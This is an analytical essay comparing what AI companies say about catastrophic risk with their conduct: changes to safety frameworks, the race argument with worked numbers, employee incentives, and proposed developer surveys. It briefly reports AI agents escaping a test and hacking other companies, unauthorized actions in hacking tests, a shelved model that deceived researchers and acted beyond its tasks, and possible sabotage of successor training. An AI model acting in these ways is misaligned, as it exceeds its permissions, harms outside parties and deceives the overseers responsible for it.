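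Redwood Research suggested that an outside organization should survey or interview employees, managers and leaders in a standard way across companies. An outsider could question everyone who gave a surprising answer, including a surprising no, and staff might speak more freely if their employer never saw their names. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already cooperated with an outside assessor on related questions, by taking part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

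METR wants to survey more people, while Redwood cares more about surveying people who have thought carefully about forecasting AI and understand exactly what the question means. Such people would make fewer mistakes like those Anthropic found among the five respondents, but they may also share the same assumptions. A surveyor could ask both a larger sample of staff and people with this forecasting background, and report their answers separately.

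An outside surveyor would not make staff better at forecasting, so METR also suggested tracking things that don't depend on opinion, such as spending on AI research and how efficiently algorithms use computing power. Anthropic could also have checked its employees' forecasts, because the question about Opus 4.6 covered only the next three months. To do so, it would have had to keep improving the software around Opus 4.6 until May 2026, a month after it introduced a stronger model.

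## What AI companies do, set against what their people say

An AI company's conduct is better evidence of how seriously it takes the risk than its chief executive's warnings about extinction, because delaying a product costs the company money and the warnings cost it very little. If its leaders mean what they say, the company should become more cautious as the danger grows, and be more careful than companies whose leaders see little danger. It should also keep the promises it made when dangerous models were still years away.

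### Whether companies became more cautious

Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their safety frameworks in 2025 and 2026. The table combines changes listed in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with OpenAI's main decisions over the same period.

| Date | Company | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next level of danger before building models at the current one | Looser |
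| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Gave up its commitment to pause, but promised regular public reports on risk | Looser, with more disclosure |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let the trust that helps govern it request outside reviews of those reports | Stricter |
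| July 2026 | Anthropic | Allowed itself to show the full reports to as few as 200 employees | Looser |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Delayed its Astra model and paused some internal work | Stricter |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra | Stricter |

Anthropic's biggest change was dropping its pause commitment in February 2026. In 2023, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. Firstpost reports that Anthropic dropped the commitment citing stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

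Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If several companies are similarly advanced and at least one is careless, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing, though it considers a case like that likely enough to plan for.

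OpenAI's clause about rivals is narrower. According to The Decoder, the company may use it only if overall risk does not increase. That can be reasonable, because a second dangerous model may add little harm once the first is available to everyone. But the people who judge the overall risk would work for the company that wants to release the second model. If every company had such a clause, one careless release could loosen the rules at all of them.

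Although OpenAI's written rules mostly became looser, its decisions about particular models became stricter after an accident. In July 2026 it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training its own models. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached "Critical", its most serious level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

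The accident seems to have slowed OpenAI more than years of warnings had, but not for long. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the delay. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and said it had significantly strengthened its protections.

Anthropic had received similar warnings. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. Most of the activity came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). But in August Anthropic concluded in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the report's safeguards. That may have been right, since the two companies' models and safeguards differed, but Anthropic reached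 this conclusion while its stated concern about risk was rising.

### Whether more worried leaders run more careful companies

Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, runs Anthropic, a company with a reputation for caution. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, grades companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. In December 2025 it gave its highest overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta got a grade in the D range, and its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, thought the chance of extinction was effectively zero. xAI also got a grade in the D range, although its founder, Elon Musk, has put the risk as high as 20%.

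A later comparison by Guidelight AI Standards, one of the groups behind the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, gave a different order. It graded five companies on their published plans for containing a model that escapes. ZURB reports that OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described what it did. Anthropic and Meta came last. The two sets of grades measure different things, and OpenAI had a recent accident to respond to, so neither shows which company is safer.

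Anthropic has also given up business on principle. In early 2026 its contract talks with the US Defense Department broke down over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The department cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). Anthropic lost more by refusing than it would have by issuing a warning, but the dispute was about how a government would use AI, not whether companies could control it.

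There are too few frontier companies to show a reliable link between what leaders say and what companies do. By August 2026, even the familiar ranking of OpenAI and Anthropic on caution looked doubtful. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described as "a bit of a script flip" OpenAI's delay and Anthropic's decision not to pause.

### Promises kept and promises rewritten

OpenAI's delay of Astra was in line with its rules. In its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company promised to have adequate safeguards during development, not just at release, for any model that reached the Critical level. It paused work to put those safeguards in place before it was sure Astra had reached that level. But the framework also allows OpenAI's leadership to reject the advice of its internal safety group, and in August the company said it was rewriting the document.

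Anthropic changed its promise to pause, which had not yet forced it to stop. The old rules could have made a difference soon afterwards, because staff reported productivity gains from Claude Mythos Preview that were high enough to matter under the threshold Anthropic had just replaced.

Because a company that can rewrite its rules may never have to break them, the timing and reasons for each change are more informative than a count of broken promises. Anthropic narrowed its security requirements on 14 May 2025, just over a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied them to. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the threats it was guarding against didn't depend much on those employees. That may be correct, but a company intent on meeting the deadline regardless of its security could have made the same change, much as NASA adjusted its engine standards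 to fit the engines it had.

A lawyer quoted by ZURB pointed out that a company can face a claim for deceptive marketing if it makes a very specific promise and fails to keep it. Companies may therefore promise less in public than they intend to do, so vague promises don't necessarily show a lack of concern.

OpenAI's clearest act of restraint was its decision in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision and gave safety as the reason. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had ignored instructions in tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

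OpenAI gave something up by shelving the model, which was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without help. But the company had already released three other models that month, so it still had new products to sell. Customers also don't want an assistant that deceives them, so a company that cared only about sales might have shelved it too. Holding back a model that customers would have liked would be stronger evidence of caution.

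### What employees told Axios

By November 2026, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills (2026) reported this for Axios in *Scoop*, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

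Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first. This fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, but not Samuel Marks's remark that senior staff at Anthropic are more worried. Both accounts could be true if Marks meant senior researchers rather than executives. The accounts of two dozen unnamed people are also not enough to establish how common a view is among thousands of staff, especially since worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter.

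An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to allow more time for security. Mills does not report how long the delay lasted, so it is hard to tell how much it set the company back.

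Anthropic's point about internal models also applies to its own conduct. Its August report described a system called Model 2, which the company had no plans to release but its staff used "heavily" for programming and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Holding a model back prevents customers from misusing it but does less to reduce the danger that the model itself will cause harm. In its policy, Anthropic says that AI sabotage is for now most likely to be a concern inside large AI companies, where models could interfere with the training and testing of their successors.

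### The race argument

Someone can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still have a consistent reason to build it. The race argument is that stopping would not reduce the risk because less careful rivals would continue. Anthropic makes this argument in its policy, warning that if careful companies paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

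To see how the argument works, suppose someone will build extremely powerful AI whatever a particular company does. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if a rival builds it first, but 15% if this company does, because it is more careful. If the company continues, it has a 40% chance of being first.

risk if the company stops = 20%

risk if it continues = 40% × 15% + 60% × 20% = 18%

On these assumptions the company should continue, even though an 18% chance of catastrophe is terrible. A critic who cites the 18% as proof that the company is acting against its own beliefs has failed to compare it with the risk if the company stopped.

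But the company's case rests entirely on the two-point difference. Suppose that an additional strong competitor makes everyone hurry, which adds two points to the risk whoever builds the system first. Continuing then gives

40% × 17% + 60% × 22% = 20%

and the advantage is gone. If the company is also a little less careful than it thinks, so that its own risk is 19% instead of 17%, the total rises to 20.8% and continuing makes things worse.

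The surveys of developers don't measure this difference, and a stake in the company could easily bias an employee's estimate of it. Employees would only need to overrate their company's care a little, or underrate how much the company makes its rivals hurry. Preparing a case for fifteen minutes was enough to shift debaters' beliefs about plain facts, and these questions are much harder to check.

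Companies can't all be right that they are safer than whoever would replace them. If a company's customers and researchers would spread out among its rivals when it stopped, then the least careful company, at minimum, would reduce the risk by stopping. Its employees may find the race argument just as convincing as everyone else does.

The same figures provide a much stronger argument for slowing down together. If a joint slowdown would cut the risk to 5%, it would be 13 points better than continuing, while continuing is only two points better than stopping alone. Stopping alone could even be the better choice if it might persuade others. With a 14% chance of causing a joint slowdown, it would give

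14% × 5% + 86% × 20% = 17.9%

which is slightly lower than the risk of continuing. A company that relies on the race argument therefore needs to estimate how governments and rivals would react if it stopped, as well as which of them would take its customers.

Recent events support both sides of this dispute. OpenAI's deal with the Defense Department shows how quickly a rival can step in. But OpenAI also slowed down in August without waiting for its competitors. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Anthropic still decided it did not need to pause. OpenAI's delay was short and mainly concerned hacking, so Anthropic had some reason not to treat it as the end of the race. But if longer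 slowdowns by rivals also failed to change a company's plans, the race could no longer be its main reason for continuing.

### Lobbying and the stock market

A company that sincerely relies on the race argument should want rules that bind its rivals as well as itself. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause, and Amodei called for binding regulation. Altman said in the summer that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier". These actions are consistent with the argument, but the companies give up less by taking them than they would by stopping. Rules that kept every company in its current position could also benefit those already ahead.

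Political spending by a company's leaders can give a different impression from its public statements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* refers to reporting that OpenAI's statements about the fund left out key details. An executive's donation is not company policy, but a legislator who hears a company ask for regulation will reasonably want to know what political causes its leaders fund.

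The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* notes that both companies' warnings in June came alongside new releases and filings for stock market listings. In early September, Anthropic updated its models to answer complaints that they cost too much and refused requests too readily, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Making a model refuse less is not necessarily reckless, since some refusals protect nobody, but it is also what a company would do to please customers before selling shares.

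Anthropic had listed on the Nasdaq by late November. Mills reports that Amodei repeated at the time his concern that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. A listing makes it easier for employees to sell their shares, which could make leaving less of a financial sacrifice for a worried employee. It also gives the company many more owners who may object if it delays a profitable model. In *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post, a supporter of the staff letter worries that the two leading companies must keep up with each other while justifying their valuations. Anthropic's promise to hold back even when doing so hurts the company has not yet been tested much since the listing.

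### How responsible people can make up an irresponsible company

A company can make an irresponsible decision even if nobody there has misjudged the risk. Suppose a company can race ahead, with a 10% chance of destroying the world, or slow down, with a 30% chance of going bankrupt. Either disaster would make its shares worthless. A company that considers only the value of its shares will race ahead, because 10% is less than 30%, even if everyone who works there would prefer to slow down.

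Employees could refuse, but each of them faces a smaller version of the race argument. An engineer may expect that if she refuses to work on a dangerous model, she will lose her job, her manager will give the task to someone less careful, and the model will be delayed by only a week. If fifty engineers refused together, the company might have to stop, but none of them knows whether the others would join her.

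Ordinary management can unintentionally make motivated reasoning harder to overcome. When worried employees resign, the company replaces them with people who are happier to do the work. A company may also restrict information for good security reasons, as Anthropic did when it allowed itself to limit access to its full risk reports to 200 people. It still shares lightly redacted versions more widely and has a process for anonymous complaints, but employees who can't see the same evidence will find it harder to object together.

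Employees who are trapped by a coordination problem are likely to say privately that the work ought to stop, and to welcome a rule that would stop everyone. Motivated reasoning is more likely to lead employees to believe that continuing is right, and to find faults in such a rule when it is about to take effect. The insiders who told Axios that companies should stop training seem to belong to the first group, like Rotblat's colleagues who stayed at Los Alamos because they feared for their careers. "Pacing the Frontier" also suggests that many employees would accept a common rule, but they have not yet had to accept one that would require them to give up much.

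Denial could still affect the people who make the decisions. In Bénabou's model it spreads from managers to workers, but even without that spread, a few executives who overrate their safeguards could keep a company racing while most of the staff see the danger clearly.

### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith studied AI risk for nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and left in November 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. He thought Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that destruction, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

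He did not think the benefits of superintelligence justified the risk. In his view, the only acceptable reason for a company to try to build it was that someone else might do so anyway. He thought a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try yet, including Anthropic. But he thought the actual world was probably better with Anthropic than without it, because the company could do useful safety research, set an example and support good regulation. He was "less sure than I'd like to be" about this.

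Carlsmith also separated the company's effect on the world from his own. A person can do good at a harmful organization if their work is useful enough, and he knew people who he thought were doing so. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that every safety researcher at a company could be right to stay while the company as a whole does harm. Their work might reduce the risk by two percentage points while the company's other work raises it by five. If the researchers' reputation also helps the company recruit and reassure regulators, they may be partly responsible for that five-point increase.

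He named several ways the job could bias him. Colleagues might hold the same assumptions, and a high salary or shares in the company could make him less willing to say things that hurt it. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed, and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and could afford a fall in the value of the shares. Anthropic had also agreed that he could write about AI without its approval, except about his work there.

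One reader commented that the essay read like a full justification for not taking the job. Another replied that Carlsmith had simply weighed the arguments differently. We can't tell from his conclusion which reader is right, because an unbiased person could have reached it from the same premises. The views he published before he started the job are more useful, because other people can compare his later views with them. In March 2026, while working at Anthropic, Carlsmith published a long essay about restraining AI development, so he was at least still willing to discuss the subject in public.

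He thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, but he did not say what would show that the time had come. He was also wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when doing so would badly damage its business. Without a stopping point chosen in advance, he could find a reason to continue each time the danger increased, and each reason might look sound at the time.

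### Asking developers when they would stop

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) shows how researchers could ask about stopping points. It surveyed 111 American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Most had worked in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050, and how high a risk of catastrophe people should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI.

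About 26% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, though most gave lower figures. On the second question, 35% said the highest risk they would accept was below 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

Fifty-six people gave concrete answers to both questions.

| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | Share of the 56 | People |
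|---|---|---|
| Above it | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| Below it | 39% | 22 |

The institute stressed that 61%, or 34 people, put the risk at or above their own limit. Those 34 people were 31% of everyone surveyed. Respondents chose from ranges, so some of the nine people in the middle row may have thought the risk was slightly below their limit. The institute recruited people through its professional networks, with support from the Future of Life Institute, so the sample probably has a higher share of people who worry about AI than the profession as a whole.

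Asking people both how high they think the risk is and how much risk they would accept is still clearly better than asking for only one of these. If two people put the risk at 5%, but one would accept 10% and the other only 1%, only the first has a reason to carry on. A survey that asked only for the probability would make them look as if they agreed.

However, the two numbers leave out the race argument. A respondent might put the risk at 10% and accept no more than 1%, but believe the risk would rise to 12% if American companies stopped, so he could support continuing without contradicting himself. A survey of AI developers would therefore need a few more questions.

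| Question for an employee | What the answer could reveal |
|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe if your company continues, and if it stops alone? | Whether the race argument supports their work, and by how much |
| How likely is one if your main rival continues, and if it stops alone? | Whether they judge their own employer more kindly |
| At what level of risk should your company stop alone? | Whether they have a limit that could affect their own work |
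| At what level should all companies stop together? | Whether competition is really what keeps them going |

The second question would be especially useful if several companies took part. Suppose employees of one company think that the risk would rise by two points if their company stopped and fall by one if its rival did, while the rival's employees think the reverse. The two groups can't both be right. If specialists with similar knowledge but no shares in either company expected little difference in both cases, that would suggest both groups were favouring their own employer. Part of the gap could still arise because each group knows its own safeguards best, and because people prefer to join a company they trust.

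An outside organization would have to run the survey and keep individual answers private, or employees might give the answers their managers wanted. It should also ask the same people every year. If an employee puts the risk at 10% in the first year and says her company should stop at 15%, she has set a limit before it is inconvenient. If a year later she puts the risk at 18% and her limit at 25%, she may have learned something that justifies a higher limit. But if most of her colleagues have raised their limits by about as much as their estimates, and people without a stake in the company have not done the same, motivated reasoning becomes a much more likely explanation.
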